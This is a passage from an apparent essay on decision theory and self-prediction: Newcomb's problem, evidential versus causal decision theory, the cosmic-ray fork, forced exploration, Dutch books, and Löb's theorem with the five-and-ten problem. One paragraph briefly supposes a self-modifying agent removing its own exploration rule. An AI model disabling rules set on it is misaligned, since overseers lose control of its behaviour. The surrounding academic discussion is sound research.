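3. Whatever the opaque box holds, buying the ticket and taking one box therefore leaves her $200 better off than refusing the ticket and taking both.
4. So she buys the ticket and takes one box.

If the ticket's prize and price are both divided by ten, it pays $300 and costs $180. The ratio of price to prize is still 0.6, but she refuses because winning would gain her only $120, which is less than the $1,000 she would give up. Her answer depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so we can't infer from it how likely she thought she was to take one box.

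Rabinowicz finds a hidden assumption in the last step. Ada should pay $1,800 only if she is sure that she will then take one box, because otherwise she might buy the ticket and take both boxes out of habit. She could be sure of this if she were certain that she always does what is best. But then she would also be certain which act she was about to perform, which the weak thesis rules out, so Spohn's defense of the strong thesis would rely on denying the weak one.

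A small repair fixes the argument. Ada need only think that she would probably take one box if she bought the ticket. The offer then raises her credence that she will take one box, so it can't be used to measure what that credence was before. But this seems to apply equally to a choice she will make next year, and few philosophers want to deny that people can forecast their distant choices. For next year's choice, the offer could still measure her credence if she forgot the ticket as soon as she bought it, because the ticket would then give her no new reason to take one box. But if she chooses a box at the same moment as she buys the ticket, she has no time to forget.

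Rabinowicz accepts that a person has no betting rates for the acts she is choosing between, but denies that she therefore has no credences about them. Objects have temperatures even if a thermometer that heats whatever it touches can't measure them. He describes a bet that could in principle measure such credences. Ada agrees on a price for the $3,000 ticket without knowing at all whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the agreement gives her no incentive to take one box or both. If she guards against the worse of the two outcomes, she will agree only to a price of 30 cents, which is her credence times the prize. He admits that people almost always have some idea which side of a bet they will be on.

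### Levi's argument

Levi's own argument uses a ticket on the act that Ada prefers. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if she takes both boxes and costs $99, and let X be whatever the opaque box contains. She now has four options:

| | Ada takes both boxes | Ada takes the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | X + $1,001 | X − $99 |
| Refuses the ticket | X + $1,000 | X |

Buying the ticket and taking both boxes is best at any price below $100, and at $100 it is as good as refusing the ticket and taking both. Ada's fair price is therefore the full $100, and her betting rate is 1. If that rate is her credence, she is certain that she will take both boxes. Levi also holds that an act is not open to a person who is certain she won't perform it. The only act open to Ada would then be the one her theory of rational choice recommends. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so no theory could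 recommend against an act that was open to the person choosing. To avoid this result, Levi denies that Ada has credences about her options.

Rabinowicz replies with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, Ada could be willing to buy the ticket and take both boxes, yet unwilling to pay $100 for the ticket considered on its own.

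Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that there is no room for such doubts. If buying the ticket and taking both boxes is one of Ada's options, she must take for granted that she will do both if she chooses to. She could consider the ticket on its own only by treating the boxes as outside her control, and then she would no longer be deliberating about them. Levi says that a deliberating person's credences about her own acts would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that contributes nothing to her decision, because she could not use them to work out which act is best. He does not say that having them would make her incoherent, so his thesis is more modest than it first appears.

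Probabilities for one's own choices may still be useful during deliberation. Rabinowicz observes that beginning to deliberate gives a person no evidence against her earlier forecast of her choice, so she has no reason to drop it unless it does harm. The forecast may even help her decide what to think about. If an act looks unattractive at first and she is unlikely to choose it, she can sensibly spend less time on it. But spending less time could be a mistake for Ada. Her 99.99% confidence is no reason to take both boxes, but it might lead her to stop listening before her friend has finished explaining why she should take only one.

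Levi also concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem. His reason is that descriptions of the predictor can smuggle in a probability for the agent's choice. Suppose Ada believes not only that the predictor forecasts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers correctly, but also that 99% of forecasts of each kind come true. Let *x* be the probability that she takes one box and *y* the probability that the predictor forecast it. Then

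*x* = 0.99*y* + 0.01(1 − *y*) and *y* = 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*),

and the only solution is *x* = *y* = 0.5. She could not believe all this and also be 99.99% sure of taking both boxes. But EDT needs only the probability of a full box given each act, as Rabinowicz notes, and Ada can have that without any credence about her own choice. CDT is in more difficulty, because its expected values use the plain probability that the box is full, which the strong thesis takes away. Even so, Ada can see that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that probability is.

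### Two uses of "credence"

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief, and that people could not make deliberate decisions without beliefs about what they will decide. Under the right conditions, such beliefs are self-fulfilling. When Ada becomes confident that she will take one box, her confidence helps to make her do so, and is therefore evidence that she will. On this view, she has a credence in each act while she deliberates, and it rises or falls as that act comes to look better or worse. She may also ignore her past record while she deliberates, which Joyce later called evidential autonomy. If he is right, her forecast can change from 99.99% for two boxes to near-certainty of one without the very strong evidence that Bayes' theorem would normally require.

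Alan Hájek, another critic, calls Levi's view the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Liu and Price (2019) quote his objections at length in *Heart of DARCness*. If the thesis were true, people's credences about their own choices would vanish when deliberation began and reappear when it ended, and neither change would follow the Bayesian rule for responding to evidence. They would also lose some credences about the consequences of those choices. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could not have a credence about whether she will worry. Hájek adds that people usually know more about their own intentions than onlookers do, so it would be odd if onlookers could forecast people's choices but the people making them could not.

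Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, a detective called Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something relevant, and she is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75% sure would be misleading, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Real people need time to update, and they may have no settled credence while they do so.

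Liu and Price also offer a deeper explanation, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining considers the weather, not her own mind. In the same way, someone who asks herself what she is about to do normally answers by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest-house owner who asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast today, and then whether he expects to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. His phone might predict his order from his past breakfasts, but it isn't responsible for deciding what he eats.

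On this diagnosis, much of the dispute is verbal. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price point out that Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, while Levi's side keeps intentions and beliefs apart. Both sides agree that a person who is deciding does not settle what she will do by consulting her record. Joyce says it is always a fallacy to argue from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". If Ada's old figure of 99.99% is still stored in her memory, one side will call it a credence and the other a record of a former credence.

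For an argument that aims to change Ada's mind, the difference is larger. If the strong thesis holds, her forecast and her belief about her procedure have both lapsed, so she can seriously consider taking one box without first needing evidence with a likelihood ratio in the thousands. But her habits remain. If she does in fact rank acts by their effects, she will still compare the effects and take both boxes, whether or not she has an opinion about how she decides. Afterwards she will still have all her earlier evidence about herself, plus this choice. If the strong thesis fails, she keeps her near-certain prior throughout, and she will take one box only if something changes that prior or she acts against it.

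### When self-prediction becomes an excuse

In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but thinks he has overlooked a real puzzle. Suppose a woman is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Now suppose that she always keeps her resolutions but has to win a place in the race through a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova argues that the woman should not treat them alike, because only whether she keeps training is up to her.

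Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without abolishing it. The statistics still matter, because a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try in a way that is bound to fail. Vavova suggests two ways to make room for the difference. The runner might be more confident of success than her record alone would justify, or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Vavova regards both suggestions as sketches and intends them for things that are hard to do. Leaving $1,000 on a table takes very little effort, so they don't help much with Ada's choice today. They would apply better if her friend persuaded her to change how she makes decisions in general, which might be as hard as training for a marathon.

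Predicting one's own conduct is sometimes plainly an evasion. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. White sees this as a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for refusing to take responsibility for oneself. The friend treats his choice as something to speculate about, when it is his to make. Ada would be doing the same if she told her friend, "You've convinced me that one box is better, but I'm a two-boxer, so I'll take both."

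White thinks people may take their known weaknesses into account. A woman who expects to say something cruel if she phones her mother may be right to send an email instead. He contrasts her with Pierre, who expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later and so tells it now, while he can impress people with it. The woman sends the email to protect her mother's feelings, which the ideal phone call would also have done. Pierre is after an advantage that a better friend would have to give up. White therefore proposes that an expected failure can justify a second-best course only when the reasons for taking it don't conflict with doing the best thing.

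Ada could use her forecast responsibly. If she is persuaded today that taking one box is better but expects to take both tomorrow, she can ask the attendant to lock the transparent box overnight. Levi would not object, since the forecast is about a later choice and not the one she is making now. The argument would then have changed her behaviour *because* she still believed that, left to herself, she would take both boxes.

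### Deliberation in rounds

If Ada still has a credence about her choice while she deliberates, how could it change when she learns nothing new? Brian Skyrms developed a mathematical answer in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and Pacuit's lecture slides, *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, set out the main ideas. A person who has not yet decided has a probability for each act, and these probabilities make up her state of indecision. The value of the status quo is the average value of the acts, weighted by those probabilities. In each round of deliberation, she works out how good each act looks and shifts probability towards those that look better than the status quo.

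Suppose two acts are worth 1.1 and 1, and each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by 1.1. If she starts out thinking there is one chance in a million that she will choose it, the odds after *n* rounds are about 1.1ⁿ to a million. They become even after about 145 rounds, when 1.1ⁿ reaches a million. Starting from Ada's one chance in 10,000, reaching even odds takes about 97 rounds. A probability of zero never rises, because zero times 1.1 is zero.

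A different rule, the Nash map, looks for acts that are worth more than the status quo and adds the difference in value to each one's probability. It then divides every probability by the new total so that they again add to 1. If the better act starts with probability zero, the status quo is worth 1 and the act is worth 0.1 more, so the act's probability is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, after one round and 50% after ten.

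| Starting probability of the better act | Rounds to even odds, multiplying by 1.1 | Rounds to even odds, Nash map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 145 | 10 |
| 0 | never | 10 |

Only the contrast at zero holds whatever the units. The number of rounds depends on them, and if the acts were worth 11 and 10, the Nash map would reach even odds in a single round. The Nash map also approaches certainty very slowly. With values of 1.1 and 1, it takes nearly 100,000 rounds to make the better act 99.99% likely, while the multiplying rule takes another 97 rounds after reaching even odds.

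As Pacuit states Skyrms's definition, a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when the act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts whenever there are any. The Nash map meets both conditions everywhere. Multiplying by 1.1 meets both unless the better act starts with a probability of zero, in which case it fails the second. Bayes dynamics, one of Skyrms's own rules, has the same limitation. A deliberator who starts with a probability of 0 or 1 for an act stays there, just as evidence cannot change a credence of 1 under Bayes' theorem.

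Pacuit argues that an agent might have reason to go through 145 rounds instead of simply doing what looks best, because she may expect her deliberation to give her information that changes her mind. In a standard example called Death in Damascus, a man is choosing between two cities and knows that Death, who predicts people well, is waiting for him in one of them. As he inclines towards one city, it becomes more likely that Death is there, so the other looks safer. When he then leans towards the other, the first looks safer again. Ada has no such problem under CDT, which favours two boxes whatever she expects to do. If something else made one box look better by a fixed amount, she could take it at once and update her credence about her choice afterwards.

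### Thinking one's way to two boxes

Deliberation can move Ada towards taking one box only if that looks better to her than taking both. Suppose she comes to value acts as EDT does, with one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. If those values stayed the same while she deliberated, a rule that multiplied her odds of one-boxing each round by 90, the ratio of the two values, would overturn her prior in three rounds.

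Some defenders of EDT deny that the values would stay the same. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that once Ada knows exactly what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the predictor saw. One-boxing would then no longer be good news about the box, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, *Philosophers' Imprint*, 2023) examines whether she can reach that point by deliberating.

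Skyrms had argued that she might not. His model uses the gap between the probability of a full box if she takes one box and its probability if she takes both. EDT favours one box as long as that gap is above 0.001, since a 0.1% chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose it equals 0.98 × 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is her probability of taking both boxes. At Ada's 0.9999 the gap is about 0.0004, so two boxes look better and she becomes surer still that she will take them. Someone who starts at 0.999 has a gap of about 0.004, so one box looks better to her. Her probability of taking both falls to about 0.0003 and stays there, because the two acts then look equally good. On these assumptions, whether she starts out 99.9% or 99.99% sure determines which act she ends up expecting to perform.

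Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that a deliberating agent raises her probability for whichever act looks better, but drops the assumption that the gap between the acts depends on how sure she is of her choice. In his model, the gap shrinks independently of that probability as she learns about her own beliefs and desires. A tie between the acts therefore doesn't end her deliberation, since she may have more to learn about herself. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but its advantage keeps shrinking until taking both looks better, and her probability of taking one box starts to fall. From any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, she ends up certain that she will take both. A follower of EDT who began 99.99% sure that she would take one box would thus lose that belief without hearing an argument from anyone else.

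This holds only if she acts with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends entirely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If Ada suspects that hidden factors also influence her, and that the predictor knows about them, then she can still learn something about the box from her choice that she can't learn by introspection. The gap may then never shrink enough for taking both boxes to look better, and she may end up taking only one.

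## How can near-certainty about oneself keep the default in place?

In Newcomb's problem, Ada's forecast of her choice gave her no reason to act on it under either theory. That changes if an unexpected choice would tell her something about her condition. Suppose she thinks that hardly anything except a stroke could make her leave the $1,000 behind. Taking one box would then be evidence both that the opaque box is full and that she has had a stroke, and if she followed EDT she would have to weigh the two. If she minded a stroke as much as losing $2 million, she would take both boxes as long as she thought a stroke would be the cause in at least 49% of the very rare cases where she took only one. Her belief that she is not a one-boxer would then be part of her reason for taking both.

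### The cosmic ray case

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a purer example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have damaged it. If the agent follows EDT, the better act looks worse to it, because if it has taken that act, it is probably damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent choosing between two paths. It is confident that it almost always goes left, and thinks that if it went right, a cosmic ray would have made it insane, with many other bad consequences. They say that an agent has gone wrong if this reasoning is why it always goes left.

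Suppose the left path is worth 5. The right path is worth 10 if the agent chooses it and −1,000 if a fault sends it there. The agent puts the chance of such a fault at one in a million and the chance of a deliberate right turn at one in a billion. The odds come from the discussion of an online post, Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, where one in a billion is the chance that the agent goes right as an experiment. Out of a billion trips, the agent therefore expects to go right 1,001 times, 1,000 of them because of a fault. The value of going right is

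(1,000 × −1,000 + 1 × 10) / 1,001 ≈ −999

so the agent goes left. It already agrees that a right turn is worth 10 to an agent in working order, and an argument for that claim would change nothing. It has to become more willing to believe that it might turn right on purpose.

Write *d* for the chance of a deliberate right turn and *f* for the chance of a fault. Going right beats going left when

(10*d* − 1,000*f*) / (*d* + *f*) > 5, which simplifies to *d* > 201*f*.

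With *f* at one in a million, *d* must exceed 0.000201.

| Chance of a deliberate right turn | Share of right turns due to a fault | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | −999 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | −495 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | −82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| about 1 in 5,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

To switch the agent's preference, an argument therefore has to make the agent consider a deliberate right turn about 200,000 times more probable. This is a large shift, but much smaller than the one needed to overturn the belief. When its preference switches, the agent is still 99.98% sure that it will go left. If each argument has a likelihood ratio of 18, like those of Ada's friend, it takes five independent arguments to make the agent prefer the right path and eight to convince it that it will probably choose that path.

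An argument can also work less directly, by giving the agent an innocent explanation for turning right. Before hearing the argument, the agent could think of almost no cause but damage. Now it can also suppose that the argument persuaded it. If it thinks such arguments persuade agents like itself more than about once in 5,000 times, turning right looks better. Every agent that reasons this way then turns right, so the estimate of one in 5,000 was far too low. An agent that is sure arguments never persuade it can't accept this explanation, so the argument doesn't persuade it.

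### Why a follower of CDT goes right

A follower of CDT goes right at once, however sure it was of going left. Soares and Fallenstein explain the calculation using Judea Pearl's method, in which the agent represents its beliefs as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent deletes the arrows leading into it, sets the act by hand, and follows the remaining arrows forward. This removes the arrow from the cosmic ray to the right turn, so a right turn is no longer evidence of a ray, and the chance of damage stays at one in a million. If damage is equally bad on either path, right is worth about 9.999 and left about 4.999.

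This agent does not need anyone to change its mind about itself. It acts against its forecast first, and the forecast catches up when the agent sees which path it is on. (Had it known that it followed CDT, it would not have been so sure of going left.)

Soares and Fallenstein attribute the EDT follower's mistake to relying on spurious correlations. Its probabilities correctly reflect what could cause it to turn right, but those causes are irrelevant to what would happen if it chose to. Soares and Fallenstein don't recommend CDT either, partly because Pearl's method needs a single point in the diagram to represent the act, whereas a machine's act arises from many transistors. The ray strikes some of those transistors, so a diagram detailed enough to show the damage may have no single point at which to cut.

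### A forecast that makes itself true

The agent that follows EDT has an accurate belief about itself, since it expects to go left and does. Ada's friend could cite the morning Ada voted as evidence that she was wrong about how she decides, but anyone who examined this agent's past trips would find only left turns and perhaps a rare malfunction.

Another agent with the same preferences, circuits and decision procedure could begin almost certain that it would go right on purpose. For that agent, a right turn would be worth about 9.999 and a left turn 5, so it would go right, and its belief would be just as accurate as the first agent's. The two agents behave differently only because they expect different things of themselves.

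Yudkowsky and Soares have a version with smaller stakes. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will need a $1,000 check-up. An agent who follows EDT and is nearly certain that she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as news of a medical bill, and so takes the $1. In general, the deliberate act must be more likely than the fault by a factor of

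(value of the default − value after a fault) / (value of the deliberate act − value of the default).

Here that is 901/99, or about 9, because the possible loss is much smaller relative to the possible gain. So how firmly a self-belief holds the default in place depends on the stakes as well as the agent's confidence.

One commenter on Demski's post blames the agent's model of the world rather than EDT. On this view, if an agent is very confident of going left and then goes right, its credences were unsound to begin with. That works for an agent that goes right, but the agent in the cosmic ray case goes left, as it expected, so we can't fault its credences for inaccuracy. The commenter concedes that EDT makes prediction circular, since what the agent will do depends on what the model predicts.

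Ellery Eells's defence of EDT suggests a way out of the circle: the agent could learn more about itself before it decides. It might, for example, test its circuits with a test that would miss fewer than one fault in 201,000. If the agent passes, a right turn is more than 201 times as likely to be deliberate as to be caused by a fault, and turning right looks better. Yet the agent is now even surer that it will go left, with a credence of about 0.999999999 instead of 0.999999. The ratio between the two explanations for a right turn had kept the default in place, and the test reversed that ratio while making a right turn less likely overall.

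The agent uses circuits that may be damaged to run the test. A faulty agent might therefore report that it is working properly, like the subject in Christensen's experiment, whose drug left him feeling clear-headed. The test helps only if faults that make the agent go right rarely corrupt the test too.

### Forced exploration

An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own choice avoids dividing by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this doesn't make its estimates reasonable. The agent at the fork obeys Cromwell's rule and still goes left, because it expects to take the other path only if its hardware fails, and what happens in a hardware failure is a poor guide to what would happen if it chose that path.

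The online post *Musings on Exploration* explains that an estimate is also fragile when it depends on a very unlikely act. The agent gets −999 by dividing the contribution of right turns to its overall expected value (about −0.001) by the probability of a right turn (about 0.000001). If it misjudges that contribution by 0.001, its estimate for going right is off by about 1,000. The agent's default therefore depends on the estimate it is least able to get right.

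One remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries every act as an experiment, each with a small probability epsilon. If the agent goes right at random on one trip in a thousand, the right path is worth about 9 even before the first experiment, so the agent usually goes right. At one trip in 100,000, the right path would still be worth −82, and the agent would go left except when experimenting. To change the default, experiments must outnumber faults by more than 201 to 1.

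In other cases exploration helps by giving the agent feedback. Garrabrant's talk *What would I do* describes an algorithm that plays a game repeatedly. One option always wins and the other wins half the time. The algorithm estimates its chance of winning given each choice and picks the option with the higher estimate. If it estimates that the better option would almost certainly lose, it may pick the worse one forever, because it never tries the better option and so never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate.

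Garrabrant's solution is to have the algorithm take any option to which it gives a probability below epsilon. The algorithm then learns what the better option is worth and ends up choosing it all but epsilon of the time. If epsilon is 0.001, an agent that is 99.99% sure it will go left goes right instead, so it cannot remain that sure and be correct. When an audience member called this requirement awful, Garrabrant agreed but said it was the best method then available for such problems.

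The experiments can become rarer over time, but not too quickly. *Density zero exploration*, a post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, treats an agent's beliefs as the result of bets among traders. A trader may bet that a good strategy would turn out badly, and if that bet keeps the agent from trying the strategy, it is never settled. Suppose the chance of an experiment is 1/2 on the first round, 1/4 on the second, and so on. These chances add up to 1, so the agent can expect only one experiment in total, and a rich enough trader can afford to bet against the strategy throughout. The chances must add up to infinity for such traders to lose as much as they should.

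Exploration works only if the agent can't foresee it. Suppose the agent knows that it experiments only on Sundays. If it finds itself turning right on a Monday, it can rule out an experiment, and damage is again by far the most likely reason. Its estimate for going right then returns to −999. It may also treat Sundays as a special case and not apply what it learned then to the rest of the week. Demski and Garrabrant therefore favour a rule like Garrabrant's, which makes an agent do something else when it is too sure of what it will do.

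Even when the agent can't foresee its experiments, an act may have different consequences as a rare surprise than as a regular habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A single random theft might pay very well, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or might see no point in punishing a one-off, so the agent could learn that stealing pays. But if the agent made a habit of stealing, the interviewer would see that and not hire it.

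In Newcomb's problem, the same limit could strengthen Ada's default. Suppose the predictor can detect her general disposition but not her random experiments. On the rare occasion when chance made her take only the opaque box, she would find it empty, because the predictor had correctly identified her as a two-boxer. She would conclude that one-boxing doesn't pay, even though the predictor would have filled the box for someone disposed to one-box.

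*Predictable Exploration* discusses this problem and proposes that the agent experiment with whole policies, in a way that others can foresee. Ada might, for example, spend a month as a reliable one-boxer. But if she can foresee her own experiments, her estimates for the acts she won't perform become unreliable again. The post suggests that the agent choose its policy early, before it has thought enough to predict its own experiments. Other agents that have thought for longer could still predict them. The post calls this solution "somewhat unprincipled" and leaves open how early the agent can sensibly choose.

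Some experiments are also too dangerous to try even once. *Musings on Exploration* mentions launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that explores for ever in a world with such traps is bound to fall into one. The post predicts that an agent able to modify itself would remove the exploration rule, though a commenter replies that the agent would keep the rule if it recognised how useful it was. The post favours exploring only when the agent expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. That standard would not help the agent at the fork, because it thinks it already knows what each path is worth and expects a right turn to reveal only that its circuits are damaged.

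### Betting against the gap

The agent at the fork estimates the right path at −999 if it supposes that it has turned right, and at 9.999 if it asks what turning right would bring about. Demski argues that an agent whose estimates differ in this way can lose money and get nothing in return. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality.

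The argument concerns an agent that follows CDT. Before it decides, it bets using its ordinary probabilities, on which a right turn is strong evidence of damage. While it decides, it uses causal estimates, on which a right turn is no evidence of damage. A bookmaker can therefore sell the agent a bet before it decides and buy the bet back for less while it is deciding.

A commenter called Diffractor objected that the bets might change the decision. In Diffractor's version of the fork, left is worth 0, right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000, so left is the better path. To exploit the agent when it turns right, the bookmaker first has to make it willing to turn right. A bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right undamaged would do that, because right would then be worth −10 − 1 + 12, or 1. But the agent would then have a good reason to go right, so a right turn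 would no longer be a sign of damage. The two estimates would no longer differ, and the bookmaker would have nothing to exploit.

Demski replied with bets too small to affect the choice of path, using a one-in-a-million chance of a ray and a one-in-a-billion chance of an experiment:

1. Before deciding, the agent agrees to pay 0.01 if it goes right, in return for 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has struck. If it goes right, a ray is almost certainly the cause, so the deal looks worth about 0.01 in that case.
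2. While deciding, the agent can receive 0.001 if it goes right, provided it pays 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has struck. By its causal estimate a ray is very unlikely, so it accepts.
3. The two payments of 0.02 cancel out. If the agent goes right, it loses 0.009 whether or not a ray has struck, and if it goes left, it neither gains nor loses.

An EDT agent would refuse the second deal because it would still treat a right turn as evidence of a ray. Demski wanted the agent to lose in every case, and later devised a version in which it buys a bet in advance and sells it back at half price while deciding, whichever path it takes. The objection partly remains, because if a fault sends the agent right, it is unclear whether the agent is still choosing anything, including whether to accept a bet.

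Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, present a related argument with two scenarios. In the first, an agent that follows CDT makes a single choice and loses money on average. The second adds a later choice, which makes the loss certain. Defenders of CDT have replied to such arguments. In a case of Arif Ahmed's, for example, an agent can press a button and is then offered a bet on whether a predictor foresaw its choice. If it presses the button and takes the bet, it is certain to lose 50 cents. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that CDT also seems to permit not pressing the button, so the agent could avoid the certain loss while still following CDT.

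An agent that follows EDT can lose money too. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, asks it for $100 million. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the request arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so the agent pays. As at the fork, it chooses an act because the act is evidence of a good outcome, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Agents that would pay lose about $100.2 million on average, and agents that would refuse lose $0.6 million.

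The betting argument therefore gives some reason to think that the causal and conditional estimates should agree, but it doesn't show which one to correct. At the original fork, where the right path is worth 10, they would agree if the agent habitually went right, because both would then be about 9.999. The argument also gets weaker as the agent becomes surer of what it will do. Demski notes that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to the probability of the act, and the argument does not apply to an act with probability zero. With Demski's odds, a bookmaker who offered the two small deals on every trip would make about 0.009 in a million trips.

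## What happens when an agent proves things about its own decision?

The agent at the fork kept to a bad default because of what it believed about itself. An agent can also abandon a good default by reasoning about itself. This happens in two problems from the study of embedded agents, which model themselves as part of the world they reason about. In each problem, the agent follows a valid argument about its own decision and does worse as a result. Both problems depend on a theorem about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

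### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so a sentence of PA can describe what a program will output or which statements are provable from PA's axioms. In the usual notation, □P means "P is provable" and → means "if … then".

Mathematicians take it for granted that if they can prove something, it is true, which in symbols is □P → P. Löb's theorem tells us when someone working inside PA can prove such a sentence. This is possible only if P itself is provable:

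□(□P → P) → □P

If P is "0 = 1", a proof of □P → P in PA would show that PA can't prove 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. But by Löb's theorem, PA would then also prove 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that is equivalent to the claim that it is provable, and Löb showed in 1955 that any such sentence is in fact provable, as Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) recount in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*. The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that □P → P is provable, and reason as follows:

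1. Suppose L is provable. A proof can be checked mechanically, so it is also provable that L is provable.
2. L amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Putting these together gives a proof of P.
3. If P is provable, then P is true, by the assumption we started with. So P is true.
4. We have now proved that if L is provable, then P. But that is L itself, so L is provable, and P follows.

### The five-and-ten problem

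An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give it the following program:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

A second program represents the rest of the world and pays the agent the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent has that program's code and its own. It takes the $10 by default, and it seemingly could never find a proof against doing so, since the $10 bill is worth more.

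Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search will find a proof of it.
2. In P the $5 bill yields more than the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $0" has a false first part, so it is true.
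5. Both halves of P are therefore true. This shows that if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true *because* the agent takes the $5. Because the agent doesn't take the $10, it is also true that if it takes the $10 it gets $10, and that if it takes the $10 it gets a million dollars. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since an agent that stopped searching before it found the proof would have taken the $10.

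The agent can see its own code throughout, so its belief about its decision procedure never changes. The argument changes both its prediction of what it will do and what it does. The new prediction is correct, but the agent ends up with $5 less than it would have had without the argument. So even a valid argument with a true conclusion can lead an agent to a worse choice, and an agent that changes its choice after reasoning about itself has not necessarily reasoned well.

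The same theorem can also improve a choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a program called DupocBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove, within a set limit on its search, that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two copies meet, each can find its proof only if the other does. A version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, due to Andrew Critch, guarantees that both find the proof if the limit is high enough, so they cooperate. DupocBot and the five-and-ten agent both leave their defaults because of a proof that makes its own conclusion true. DupocBot gains and the five-and-ten agent loses because their programmers told them to act on proofs of different statements.

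### Why 95% certainty does not prevent it

Unlike any real agent, the five-and-ten agent knows exactly what situation it is in. An agent might know its own code perfectly but still be unsure of the hardware that runs it. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

Suppose in the other 5% of cases the agent values the $10 bill correctly, using a method that involves no proofs about itself. If it can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing in the five-and-ten problem, it values the bill at 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10, or $0.50. The $5 bill is still worth $5, so the agent takes that, and the sentence it proved is true as before. Löb's theorem then applies as it did when the agent was certain. The agent's doubt would prevent this only if it thought it was more than 50% likely to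 be in some other situation.

People easily choose the $10, even though they too can make absurd predictions about things they know they won't do. Someone might say, for example, that if she took the $5, she would have to be blind. This prediction does her no harm because she is taking the $10 anyway, whereas the agent's absurd prediction is about the better option.

### Playing chicken

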